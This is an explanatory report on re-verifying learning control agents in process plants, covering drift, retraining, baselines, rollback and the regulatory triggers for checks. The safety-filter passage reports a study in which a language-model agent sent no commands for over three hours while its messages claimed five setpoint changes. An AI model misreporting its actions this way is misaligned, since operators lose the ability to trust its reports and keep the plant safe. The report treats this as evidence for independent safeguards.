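# Re-verifying learning control agents in industrial plants: periodic checks, monitoring and safe expansion of the knowledge base

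## Learning control agents in plants, and why an approval can lapse

A learning control agent is software that acts on an industrial process by moving valves or changing setpoints or schedules. Its behaviour can change after start-up through new data or added knowledge. Before the agent takes over any part of a chemical plant or refinery, the operator tests and approves it for a stated range of conditions. The approval is based on evidence about one version of the agent in one condition of the plant, and both can change. Re-verification is the formal check, repeated at set dates or after a change, that the agent still meets its requirements.

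### The layers of control

A process plant has several layers of automatic control before anyone adds a learning agent. The lowest layer consists of feedback loops. In each loop, a sensor measures one quantity, such as the liquid level in a vessel. A controller compares the reading with its target (the setpoint) and moves a valve to reduce the difference (the error). Most of these controllers are proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers, which compute the valve's movement from the present error, the error accumulated so far and how fast the error is changing.

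Model predictive control (MPC) usually sits above the loops. An MPC controller uses a mathematical model of the process to compute, at each step, the series of moves that gives the best predicted result over the coming minutes or hours without breaking any limit. It applies the first move, then recalculates from new measurements. Real-time optimisation sits above MPC and picks the setpoints that make the most economic sense. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes this hierarchy, in which the bottom layer acts within seconds and the upper two over longer horizons, and notes that a learned component can replace either of the upper two.

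What an agent can do well depends a good deal on its place in the control hierarchy. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, placed a language model above the MPC of a simulated distillation column, where it set two purity targets every five minutes but did not control the valves directly. The agent did best when the column had to reach new targets away from its usual operating point. In those cases, even at the unfavourable end of the confidence interval, its accumulated error was about 0.36 times that of MPC alone. When the column only had to hold steady against disturbances, the agent's accumulated error was roughly ten times that of MPC alone. Rosenthal would leave local regulation to MPC and use the agent only where targets need re-planning. This seems right for that column, but the evidence comes from one simulated column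 and mostly one language model.

The independent safety layer consists of trips, interlocks and relief devices that work without the agent and can override it. A trip typically has its own sensor and shuts a valve or stops a pump when the reading crosses a fixed limit. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, tells developers to ensure that AI cannot interfere with the systems that provide primary protection.

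A software filter on the agent's commands is different, although it often has a similar name. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language-model agents change setpoints on a real air-handling test plant. A filter checked every command against a list of permitted setpoints, a permitted range and limits on the size and pace of changes. Over 14 live runs, it refused 25 of 61 commands. Fifteen of those named a setpoint that was not permitted in that run, and the agents had to discover the permitted one from the refusals. But the filter can only act on commands it receives, and in one run the agent sent none for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five setpoint changes in its messages. If a level is rising because the agent is doing nothing, only a device that measures the level itself will help.

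### The column

From here on, this report uses an invented example of an agent controlling a distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Steam heats the liquid at the bottom, the lighter part rises as vapour, and the heavier part leaves through a draw-off line. The agent adjusts the steam and draw-off valves to keep the liquid level at the bottom within 5 points of its target on a 0-to-100 gauge and to save steam. The operator has approved the agent for feeds of 80 to 120 tonnes an hour. This range is part of the agent's operating envelope, the full range of feeds, loads, weather, equipment states and actions that the approval covers. A separate high-level trip cuts the feed if the liquid level rises too far, whatever the agent is doing.

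### How the agent gets its policy

The column's agent learned by reinforcement learning. Its policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that turns the state of the process $x_t$ (level, feed, temperatures) into a control action $u_t$ (two valve positions). Each step has a cost $\phi_t$, which for the column would combine the distance from the target level with the price of the steam. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, state the problem in a form that comes down to

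$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\phi_t(x_t,u_t,x_{t+1})\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{P}\left[x_t\in\mathbb{X}_t\right]\ge 1-\delta_t .$$

The goal is to find the policy with the lowest expected total cost, provided that at every step the state stays inside a permitted set $\mathbb{X}_t$ with probability at least $1-\delta_t$. For the column, the permitted set would be all states in which the level is within 5 points of target.

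During training, the algorithm runs the current policy in a simulator, records states, moves and scores, and adjusts the policy to make moves that led to better scores more likely. It usually repeats this many thousands of times. Bloor and colleagues point out that the usual methods for constrained problems satisfy limits only in expectation, which they call typically insufficient for engineering systems. A level that is far off target for ten minutes can still look fine on average if it stays on target for the rest of the day.

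The simulator is the other weakness. Engineers can vary its uncertain parameters during training, but that does not tell them whether its equations have the right form. According to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), detailed models of chemical processes are often too complex to generate large amounts of training data, so engineers have a reason to train on simpler ones. Whether the model is detailed or simple, the finished policy carries assumptions about how the plant behaves.

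### Frozen, retrained or learning while it runs

What happens to the policy after start-up decides what an operator has to check later.

In a frozen policy, the weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusted) stay as they were on the day of approval, but the plant can still change.

With offline retraining, engineers collect operating data, train a new version of the agent away from the plant, and issue it as a replacement. Every change has a date and a version number, and engineers can test the new version before it controls the plant.

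An agent that learns online changes its own parameters while it controls the process. IET considers this inconsistent with conventional functional safety standards wherever the learning can affect safety, because those standards call for an impact assessment and a fresh verification before a changed system returns to operation. An agent that adjusts itself every few minutes leaves no time for either. In lower-risk applications, the guidance allows learning after deployment, for example in a separate system that cannot influence the plant. Someone must still re-verify and re-validate each change before it goes live, so the agent is effectively retrained offline.

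Real designs don't fit neatly into these categories. Among the work that Bloor and colleagues review, Petsagkourakis and colleagues trained a policy on an approximate model, then kept training it online so that it adapted to the true process. Zhang and Li used a learning agent to keep updating the parameters of an MPC controller as a catalyst lost activity. McClement and colleagues trained an agent offline on many simulated processes so that it could quickly retune controllers on new ones. In that last case, the network might well be frozen while the controller gains that determine how the valve moves change from day to day. It is more useful to ask a supplier which numbers between the sensor and the valve can change without a new release than to ask whether the network is frozen.

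This question matters even more for agents built on language models, because their knowledge grows as text. Joo and Kim gave their agents a description of the plant of about 45,000 characters, which included lessons that operators had first written in the operating journal. The model's weights never changed, but removing the relevant lesson from the text in two diagnosis tasks lowered the average score from 0.885 to 0.642 in one and from 1.019 to 0.856 in the other (bonus points allow scores above 1). The agents could still have searched for the lesson in the journal, but they seldom did.

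Smaller edits can matter as much. In Rosenthal's simulated column, the agent fell into a pattern of abandoning the product specification in 6 of 10 runs. Adding one line to its prompt reduced that to 0 of 10. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent with fixed weights and an external memory of outcomes and corrections. For one model, the memory raised the single-attempt success rate to 2.6 times that of a baseline with a static document store. The accumulated memory also helped other models.

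The term knowledge base has to cover everything the agent has learned or been given and acts on: policy weights, process models, rules, stored cases and procedures. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) describes it as an advantage that new procedures, or even public web pages, can be added to a controller based on a language model without anyone rewriting the control algorithm. This can make it harder to keep the approval valid, because a plant that carefully controls changes to its software may have no procedure for controlling a paragraph that someone adds to a file.

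### How far deployment has come

By late 2026 few learning agents write directly to valves. The exceptions include agents at ENEOS Materials in Japan and at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, which a later section describes. Chew, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *AI in chemical engineering*, place autonomous operations largely at the research stage, and Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Agentic AI*, consider industrial uses of language-model agents to be at an early stage too. Much of what companies announce as AI in control rooms advises people. Evonik's models for its C4 business (hydrocarbons with four carbon atoms), for example, recommend operating conditions at sites in Marl and Antwerp, and operators review the recommendations before they adjust anything. The trade magazine Chemical Processing reports that daily steam use at one distillation process fell by an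 average of 6% after a dashboard based on the models was introduced in late 2024. The figure comes from a paper by Evonik's researchers and shows only an association, so other changes in the same period may account for part of the drop. Automatic transfer of the results to the control system is still in development. Evonik is also trying software from the American firm Imubit in Singapore, in a pilot that only informs operators and engineers, according to GlobeNewswire's *Evonik and Imubit launch AI pilot in Singapore* (2026). The petrochemical producer Borouge went further and ran a proof of concept for autonomous operations with Honeywell in a live plant. The news agency WAM (2026) reports company figures for the potential gains, such as an efficiency increase of as much as 20%. Emerson's new agent features guide engineers and planners who work with simulation and planning software, according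 to Processing Magazine's *Emerson advances industrial AI platform with new agentic capabilities* (2026).

Some of the caution about learning control agents comes from long-standing practical problems. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) listed the extra engineering work, the complexity of the algorithms, the amount of data they need and open questions about closed-loop stability as plausible reasons why reinforcement learning had so few real-world applications. Even proposals to put AI at the centre of control may not let it operate the actuators directly. In *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) have their agent write the control program, while deterministic logic controls the actuators. Their demonstration used coloured lights in place of a conveyor and a robot arm.

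Advisory models also become outdated, but a person can keep their bad advice from affecting the plant as long as that person still checks it.

### What an approval covers

Verification and validation are often confused. Verification establishes, with objective evidence, that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation establishes that those requirements suit the intended use. The IET phrases the two as "have we built it right?" and "have we built the right thing?"

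For the column, verification means checking that the level stays within 5 points of target at feeds from 80 to 120 tonnes an hour, and validation means checking that this is the right requirement for the plant. Holding the level very tightly forces the draw-off to follow every swing in the feed, and the unsteady flow may disrupt the next unit downstream more than an unsteady level would disrupt the column. The agent could then pass every verification test even though the requirement was badly chosen.

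Machine-learning engineers use "validation" for a different activity, which Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) describe in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* as the frequent evaluation of a model during training by the people building it. The term "verification data" is more confusing because its meaning varies between sources. Ashmore and colleagues use it for a data set produced independently of the training data to test the trained model, whereas IET's guidance uses it for data that developers use to fine-tune the model's parameters. So when a supplier writes that a version passed on its verification data, the operator should ask whether anyone used those data to build or tune that version.

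### Two ways to lose it

The plant can change even if the agent stays the same. Engineers call this drift, a gradual or sudden change in the process or its data that makes earlier evidence less applicable. Drift also affects ordinary controllers. *Large Language Models for Control* lists changed operating conditions, ageing equipment and sensor upgrades among the typical reasons engineers return to modelling and retuning them.

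Suppose the column's agent has a frozen policy, and over a year deposits build up in the reboiler, the heat exchanger that uses steam to boil the liquid. The same steam valve opening now boils off less liquid. At a feed of 90 tonnes an hour, the agent opens the valve further and the level holds, so perhaps only the steam bill shows a change. At 118 tonnes, the valve is already fully open and the level is still rising. That combination never came up in training, which assumed clean tubes, and the agent opens the draw-off too late to keep the level within 5 points. The software is the same as when the operator approved it and the feed is within the approved range, but all the evidence for the approval came from a clean reboiler. The high-level trip still protects the column from overfilling, though it interrupts the feed. It would do the same if the agent were useless, so a working trip is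 no evidence that the approval still holds.

The agent can also change while the plant stays the same. For example, engineers might retrain the policy while the reboiler is clean, using six months of data in which the feed happened to stay below 100 tonnes an hour. The new version uses less steam and outperforms the old one on every day of those six months. However, the same weights serve all feeds, so improving the policy at 90 tonnes may have made it worse at 115, which nobody would discover until the feed rose. The old version's test results at 115 tonnes are still on file, but they don't apply to the new version. Such a change can also create legal duties, depending on the system and the country.

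Agents that rely on a hosted language model can change even when no one at the plant alters them. Rosenthal warns that suppliers of closed models withdraw named versions and update models silently. He used an open-weight model and asked for its step-by-step reasoning to be turned off, but the hosting company's software ignored the setting, so his main results unexpectedly come from a model with reasoning on.

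The two kinds of change often occur together. For example, a fouled reboiler is a good reason to retrain the agent. If the reboiler is then cleaned during a turnaround (a planned shutdown for maintenance and modification), it returns to service under an agent that has adapted to its fouled condition.

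## What laws and standards require when a deployed system changes

The EU's AI Act, the US rule on process safety and IEC 61511 (the international standard for safety trips in process plants) require checks around a change, with some monitoring or periodic review in between. None of them requires an operator to re-verify an industrial AI system every year. The closest to an annual duty is in the US rule, which requires employers to certify each year that their written operating procedures are current and accurate. An employer can do that without testing the agent. The operator therefore decides how often to re-verify the agent, and may have to justify that interval to an inspector after an accident.

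### Which plant agents are high-risk in the EU

Most duties in the AI Act apply only to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. A plant agent is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or is itself the product, under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The list includes the laws on pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. An agent can also be high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III. For critical infrastructure, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard counts six uses, all for AI intended as a safety component: digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Chemical production and refining are not among them.

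A lot then depends on what counts as a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the definition in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure endangers them. A new paragraph exempts systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation and the like. The next paragraph limits this exemption, because an AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety is still a safety component. The Omnibus lets the provider determine the intended purpose, so a supplier can describe its agent as an optimiser, but that description doesn't exempt an agent whose failure would be dangerous.

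The column's agent is meant to optimise, but without the high-level trip its failure could overfill the column. The Act's text does not settle whether to judge the agent's failure with the trip working or without it. As long as nobody sells the agent as part of the pressure equipment, the answer probably makes no difference for this column, because chemical plants are outside Annex III. The position would be different if a learned model replaced the high-level trip, because a trip's purpose is to prevent harm and EU law on pressure equipment covers safety devices as well as vessels.

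The doubt matters more in practice at, say, a waterworks where an agent doses chlorine and tries to use as little as possible. The operator would do well to assume that such an agent is high-risk, because an overdose endangers health and the Omnibus therefore counts the agent as a safety component, whatever it optimises. In May 2026, before the Omnibus, the European Commission (2026) published draft guidelines on classification, and the law firm Cuatrecasas reads them as excluding infrastructure systems that only inform or optimise. The guidelines aren't binding.

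The main duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products. A high-risk system already in service when its duties start stays outside the Act until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A recital (explanatory text) in the original Act equates "significant change" in substance with "substantial modification", the term that governs changes to high-risk systems generally. An agent that starts up in 2027 and never changes can therefore escape the duties, while an identical agent may have to comply if engineers redesign it to cope with an ageing plant. This gives operators a reason to leave an agent alone even when updating it would be safer.

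### Substantial modification and changes planned in advance

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that is substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A plant that builds an agent for its own use is therefore a provider.

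Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to a system that keeps learning are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the assessment must also have covered those changes. It gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that can require a new assessment.

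If the column's agent were high-risk, its provider could state in the documentation that engineers will retrain the policy on new operating data, that the network's structure and the two valves will stay the same, and that each new version must hold the level within 5 points in a fixed series of tests at feeds from 80 to 120 tonnes an hour. Retraining on those terms would not be a substantial modification. Approving the agent for 130 tonnes an hour probably would be, because the Act includes the conditions of use in the intended purpose. Replacing the policy with a language model would change the architecture. A new feedstock is harder to classify. The feed rate would stay in range and the software would be the same, but the tests may reveal little about how the column behaves with a different mixture, so a careful provider would name the permitted feedstocks in the documentation.

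The recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which may not fit a policy that engineers retrain offline. This probably makes little difference, since the general definition excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned. The Act does not limit how broad the plan may be, so a provider could write that the policy "may change in response to new data" and claim to have planned for everything. The best argument against that reading is that the recital requires someone to assess the changes, and nobody can assess a change that has no bounds or tests.

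The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version of the same idea for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application to market a device. The plan describes the intended modifications and how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each one, and it assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application, but a change outside the plan may need one. The column's documentation above has roughly this form, but under the AI Act the provider of an agent for critical infrastructure carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. The operator may therefore have to question the documentation as critically as an FDA reviewer would.

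For products, the assessment follows the procedure in the law covering that product, which may involve an outside body. A plant that buys a high-risk agent and then substantially modifies it takes over the provider's duties. Under the Omnibus, the original supplier must then hand over the necessary documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The supplier can avoid these obligations by clearly specifying beforehand that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. An operator should check the contract for such a clause before retraining the agent.

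### Feedback loops and monitoring

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations. A control agent has its own form of this problem, although the wording suggests decisions about people. The agent's moves determine which states the plant passes through, and those states become the next version's training data. If the column's agent always opens the draw-off early when the feed exceeds 110 tonnes, its log will contain almost no examples of a high level at high feed. A version trained on that log will learn little about recovering from that state. Engineers can reduce the problem by adding simulated upsets to the training data and by testing recovery separately.

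Article 15 also mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to make a system robust, but doesn't require them. On the column, such a plan would include a fallback controller, which is the conventional controller or manual procedure that takes over when someone switches the agent off.

Article 72 requires providers to run a post-market monitoring system. The Act defines this as everything providers do to collect and review experience from use, so that they can identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. According to a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, such monitoring is key to dealing in time with risks from systems that keep learning. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for the monitoring plan, partly to give providers more flexibility. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2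 September 2027. The Act does not set an interval, so the provider's own plan is the natural place to set one.

The provider is responsible for monitoring, but the plant has the level readings, the alarm log and the maintenance records. If the contract does not cover access to this data, the provider of the column's agent may not learn that the reboiler has fouled until the customer complains.

### Machinery that changes its own behaviour

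The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. The original date was 14 January, but a correction changed it, according to the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions. The regulation covers a plant's compressors, centrifuges and packaging lines. A distillation column has no driven moving parts, so it falls outside the ordinary meaning of machinery.

The regulation addresses "self-evolving behaviour or logic" mostly at the design stage. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include foreseeable hazards that will arise as the behaviour evolves as intended. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, allow people to correct the machine at any time, and make it possible to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems. Safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour need an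 outside assessment before sale. In effect, the manufacturer of a learning compressor controller must set bounds on the learning beforehand, but the regulation sets no date for retesting the controller.

The Machinery Regulation also treats a later digital change as a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires further protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties.

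The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's Annex I where only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. The Commission must add the missing requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The European Union lists what the acts have to reflect, including the technical requirements for high-risk systems and the articles on quality management, logs, monitoring and serious incidents. The list does not include Article 43, which contains the exception for changes determined in advance. Manufacturers of learning machinery may therefore have to rely on the Machinery Regulation's own concept of a foreseen or planned change. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risk, notes that the practical effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

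### An agent under the US process safety rule

Most agents in chemical plants will probably fall outside the AI Act's high-risk class, but many of the plants are already subject to process safety law. The US rule, 29 CFR 1910.119 (eCFR, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*), does not mention AI. It covers processes that hold listed toxic or reactive chemicals above set quantities, and most processes with 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more of flammable gas or liquid in one place. If the column separates a flammable mixture, the rule almost certainly covers it.

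The core of the rule for a changing agent is management of change. The employer must have written procedures for changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and must address five matters before any change. For a retrained version of the column's agent, they might come out as follows:

- The technical basis is the reason for retraining, such as a fouled reboiler, and the data that the engineers used.
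- The impact on safety and health includes how the new version behaves at 115 tonnes an hour if all the new data came from feeds below 100.
- Operating procedures may need new instructions on when to switch the agent off.
- The time period matters if the version suits the fouled reboiler and should leave service when the tubes are clean.
- Authorisation means a named person who can refuse the change.

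Operators must also receive information and training before the changed part of the process starts up. That could be burdensome for an agent that engineers update every week. An agent that learns online could comply only if the company applies change control to the limits on its learning rather than to each update.

The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. Plants should treat every retrained policy as a change rather than a replacement in kind, even if it has the same inputs, outputs and target of 5 points. An engineer can check a new valve against its data sheet, but only testing can show that a new policy meets its specification. Plants can keep the exemption for cases such as moving an identical copy to an identical computer. Adding a rule or procedure to a language-model agent's files also belongs under management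 of change.

The annual certification covers the written operating procedures. For the column, these should describe how operators supervise the agent, what the limits are and how to switch to the fallback controller. If the agent acts on stored procedures, the employer has good reason to check that the stored copy matches the certified one. Neither the certification nor this check measures how well the agent holds the level.

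Employers must certify at least every three years that they have evaluated their compliance with the rule, and someone knowledgeable in the process must take part in the audit. For an agent, the most revealing test may be a simple comparison of the versions that have run on the plant with the list of approved changes. A version without a change record is an audit finding even if it ran perfectly.

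A team that includes an employee with experience of the process must update and revalidate the hazard analysis at least every five years. The analysis must cover what happens when controls fail, so it should examine an agent that freezes, moves both valves the wrong way or acts on a faulty level reading. According to Appendix C, the rule's non-mandatory guidance, a checklist works well for a stable process but can miss recent changes. A checklist is therefore poorly suited to an agent that has gone through twenty versions since the last review.

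Two more provisions can lead to an earlier check. The employer must inspect and test controls as often as manufacturers' recommendations and good engineering practice call for, and more often if experience shows the need. If the agent counts as part of the controls, this is the rule's strongest basis for periodic re-verification, and a supplier that recommends an annual test helps set the interval. The employer must also begin an investigation within 48 hours of any incident that could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release. An agent could cause such an incident by nearly overfilling the column with a flammable liquid.

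Management of change, however, starts only when someone proposes a change, so it misses drift such as the fouling of a reboiler. Five years is far too long to wait for a hazard review to reveal it. The operator therefore has to monitor for drift and write its own triggers (changes or observations that make a re-verification due before its calendar date).

The EU's Seveso III Directive on major accidents similarly requires operators of the more hazardous sites to review their safety reports at least every five years, and also when a modification could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards.

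### How the agent affects the trip

IEC 61511 applies to safety instrumented systems, such as the column's high-level trip. It calls for functional safety assessments, in which a team judges whether the system still provides the protection the plant needs. The team, which includes a senior, competent person from outside the project, does one assessment after a period of operating and maintenance experience and another after a modification. The standard lets the plant set the interval between assessments during operation. It isn't a law, but the US process safety rule requires equipment to comply with recognised good engineering practice, and the US regulator has accepted the American version of the standard as an example of such practice.

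The agent is not part of the trip, so a change to the agent does not look like a modification under IEC 61511. It can still undo the assumptions behind the trip. In simplified form, the expected frequency of overfilling is

$$f_{\text{overfill}} = D \times P_{\text{fail}},$$

where $D$ is how often the level reaches the trip point (the demand rate) and $P_{\text{fail}}$ is the probability that the trip fails when it has to act. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the designers assumed one demand every ten years and a trip that fails once in a hundred demands. Overfilling is then a once-in-a-thousand-years event. If a retrained agent lets the level reach the trip once a year, the figure becomes once in a hundred years, although nobody has touched the trip and it passes every test.

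The standard calls for operators to compare the actual demand rate with the assumed one, which lets assessors catch this. It also bars designers from assuming that a control system fails dangerously less often than $10^{-5}$ times an hour, or about once in eleven years, unless that system itself meets the standard. The limit should apply at least as strictly to a learning agent, since the agent's failure rate may change with each version. An operator who changes the agent should therefore check the demand-rate assumption at the same time, even if the trip has its own schedule.

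*ISO/IEC TR 5469*, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, classifies uses of AI partly by their relation to the safety function. The column's agent belongs to the class of AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by placing more demands on it. The report describes methods and properties to consider but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC began work on a technical specification, TS 22440, to set them. It was still in draft in 2025, so any contract that cites it should state the edition and its status.

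### Standards and guidance written for AI

*ISO/IEC 22989*, the 2022 standard on AI concepts and terms, includes continuous validation in its description of an AI system's life cycle. *ISO/IEC 5338*, published in 2023, treats it as a separate process. Continuous validation means repeatedly checking, with new data from operation, that a model still performs acceptably. Much of this is verification, although the standards call it validation. Both standards are voluntary, and the organisation decides how often to check and what result is good enough. Japan's guideline on AI reliability in plant safety is also voluntary.

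In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from several other countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical processes. The document, which is not legally binding, advises owners of critical infrastructure to test and monitor AI after deployment, keep people responsible for decisions and plan for safe failure.

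Nuclear sites in Britain work under firmer rules. The Office for Nuclear Regulation attaches standard conditions to each site licence. One requires the operator to control modifications according to their safety significance, and another requires periodic review of the safety case, the documented argument that the plant is safe. A new model version in a safety-related system would need the same control as other modifications. The periodic reviews usually take place roughly every ten years, which suits concrete and pipework better than a control policy that engineers retrain every year.

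### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Binding? | What triggers a check | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Substantial modification; findings from monitoring | The provider, with an outside body for some products |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, from 20 January 2027 | First sale; substantial modification | The manufacturer or whoever modifies the machine, with an outside body for some learning safety components |
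| US rule 29 CFR 1910.119 | Yes, for covered processes | Any change except replacement in kind; serious incidents; annual, three-year and five-year dates | The employer, with a qualified team for the hazard review |
| EU Seveso III Directive | Yes, through national law | Significant modification; five-year review of safety reports | The operator |
| IEC 61511 | Not by itself, though regulators may treat it as good practice | Operating experience; modification of the safety system | An assessment team with a senior member from outside the project |
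| ISO/IEC 22989 and 5338 | No | Continuous validation on terms that the organisation sets | The organisation responsible for the system |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No | None prescribed | The developer or safety engineer who chooses to use it |
| CISA and partners' principles | No | Continued testing and monitoring | The infrastructure owner, with its suppliers |
| UK nuclear site licence | Yes, for licensed sites | Modification; periodic review of the safety case | The licensee, under the regulator's oversight |
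| FDA change plan | The plan is optional, but its terms bind once authorised | Each modification in the plan | The manufacturer, after the FDA has authorised the plan |

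## What to record and fix before the agent goes live

An operator that sets its own interval and triggers for re-verification needs to know what the agent and the plant were like on the day of approval. Suppose that, eighteen months after start-up, the level in the column often strays 4 points from its target, which is within the limit of 5. Without a record from start-up, nobody can tell whether the level has always strayed that far or whether it used to stray by only 2 points and something is getting worse.

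Engineers can separate a change in the agent from a change in the plant by running the original and current versions of the agent under the same recent conditions and comparing the results. They can't do this if a retrained version has overwritten the original.

Limits also tend to loosen over time. By the second year, the agent is saving steam and people are used to it. If a new version then lets the level stray by 5.5 points, they may be tempted to decide that 5.5 was always good enough. This is harder to do if the operator wrote down the limit before anyone saw the result.

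The operator can avoid these problems with a baseline file, a set of records that it completes before the agent takes control.

### What goes into the baseline file

Besides the feed range, the column's operating envelope should cover the composition of the feed, how fast the feed may change, the condition of the reboiler, the weather, and whether the agent may run during start-up and shutdown. The file should also list the combinations of conditions that engineers tested, because the agent may have passed tests at 120 tonnes an hour and tests with a partly fouled reboiler without being tested under both conditions at once.

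Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, describe a close equivalent, the operational design domain, which is the formally specified set of conditions under which an automated system should operate safely. They note that standards for automated driving also call for a way to detect when the system is approaching or leaving that domain, and for a controlled fallback when it does. For each limit in the envelope, the plant's file should likewise name the measurement that shows when the plant has crossed it and what happens next. On the column, if the feed rose above 120 tonnes an hour, the fallback controller would take over both valves. Fouling is harder to detect because no instrument on the column measures it directly, so engineers have to infer it from how much steam the reboiler needs.

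The register of assumptions lists what has to stay true about the plant and its data for the test results to apply. Each entry needs the value at approval and a way to check it later. Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes includes a useful checklist in its *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety*, whose second edition appeared in March 2021. The council asks developers to organise their assumptions and training data when they build the model, so that they can manage changes after start-up. For systems that optimise operation, it also asks them to confirm that the raw material stays within the range the model can interpolate. The council planned to keep revising the guidelines, so a later edition may exist.

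How people use the system is also an assumption. The council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) describes a case from Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC in which a system grades pipe corrosion from photographs. If maintenance engineers stopped confirming the images it had graded as unproblematic, the system would fall into stricter classes, even with the same software. For the column, the register might include the assumption that someone in the control room watches the level on every shift. That assumption becomes false if the company later merges two control rooms and nobody watches the level at night.

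The baseline version is the last approved, frozen version of the agent, against which engineers compare later versions. Engineers need to save the network's weights, the code that prepares the sensor readings, the limits on valve movement, the training data, the simulator and, for a language-model agent, the prompt and every file that the agent can read. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, shows whether anyone has altered the file since it was saved. If someone later improves the simulator, engineers must rerun the baseline version in the new simulator before they can compare scores.

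An agent that relies on a hosted language model may be impossible to freeze, because the supplier can update or withdraw the model. The operator can store the model's answers to a fixed set of inputs to help detect some later changes, but cannot use them to restore the old model. This is a good reason to choose a model that the plant can store itself.

The regression test set consists of stored scenarios that every new version must pass, to reveal any lost abilities. The scenarios should be concentrated near the edges of the envelope, where ordinary operating data are scarcest. Hess and colleagues note that data from such conditions are rare and costly to collect, although they may matter most for safety. The Liaison Council assumes that a simulator will be used for systems that optimise operation, because plant measurements alone are unlikely to cover cases such as running near an equipment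 limit. The tests should score the level and the steam used rather than how closely the valve moves match those of the baseline version, since a better policy may move the valves differently. The operator should also withhold some scenarios from the people who train the agent, because a pass becomes weaker evidence each time they adjust a version until it passes the same thirty tests.

The file should include thresholds for judging the test results. The limit of 5 points is a requirement, so a version that breaks it fails. The file should also contain a tighter warning value and a limit on how much worse than the baseline a new version may be, for example in steam per tonne of feed. The council suggests performance targets with margins. It also lets the plant owner and supplier agree on numerical targets for a learned component during development, once they have seen trial results. That makes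 sense for the prediction error of a model inside the agent, because nobody knows in advance what is achievable. It would be a mistake for the 5-point limit, which should depend on what the column can tolerate.

Each trigger needs a measurable value, a person who watches for it and a deadline for the re-verification. "Significant fouling" is a poor trigger because two engineers can disagree about whether it has occurred. A better trigger would be a steam valve that stays more than 90% open for an hour while the feed is below 110 tonnes.

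Each role should be assigned to a named person, or at least to a job title that one person holds at a time. The council considers the plant owner's involvement essential even when a supplier leads the project, since a supplier can't easily judge what a wrong output would do to the plant. It also separates the staff who carry out each step from those who review it. On the column, someone other than the engineer who trains a new version should accept it, and the shift supervisor should be able to switch the agent off without asking anyone.

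Rollback means returning to the baseline version after a fault or a failed check. The council's checklist includes a mechanism for doing this quickly, but the operator should also try it on the running column before relying on it. A common problem is that the valves move suddenly when a PID controller takes over, because the error it has accumulated doesn't match their current positions. The baseline version may also be the wrong one to return to. If engineers retrained the agent because the baseline version couldn't handle a fouled reboiler, the fallback controller should take over until they have a version that can.

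### How strict the checks have to be

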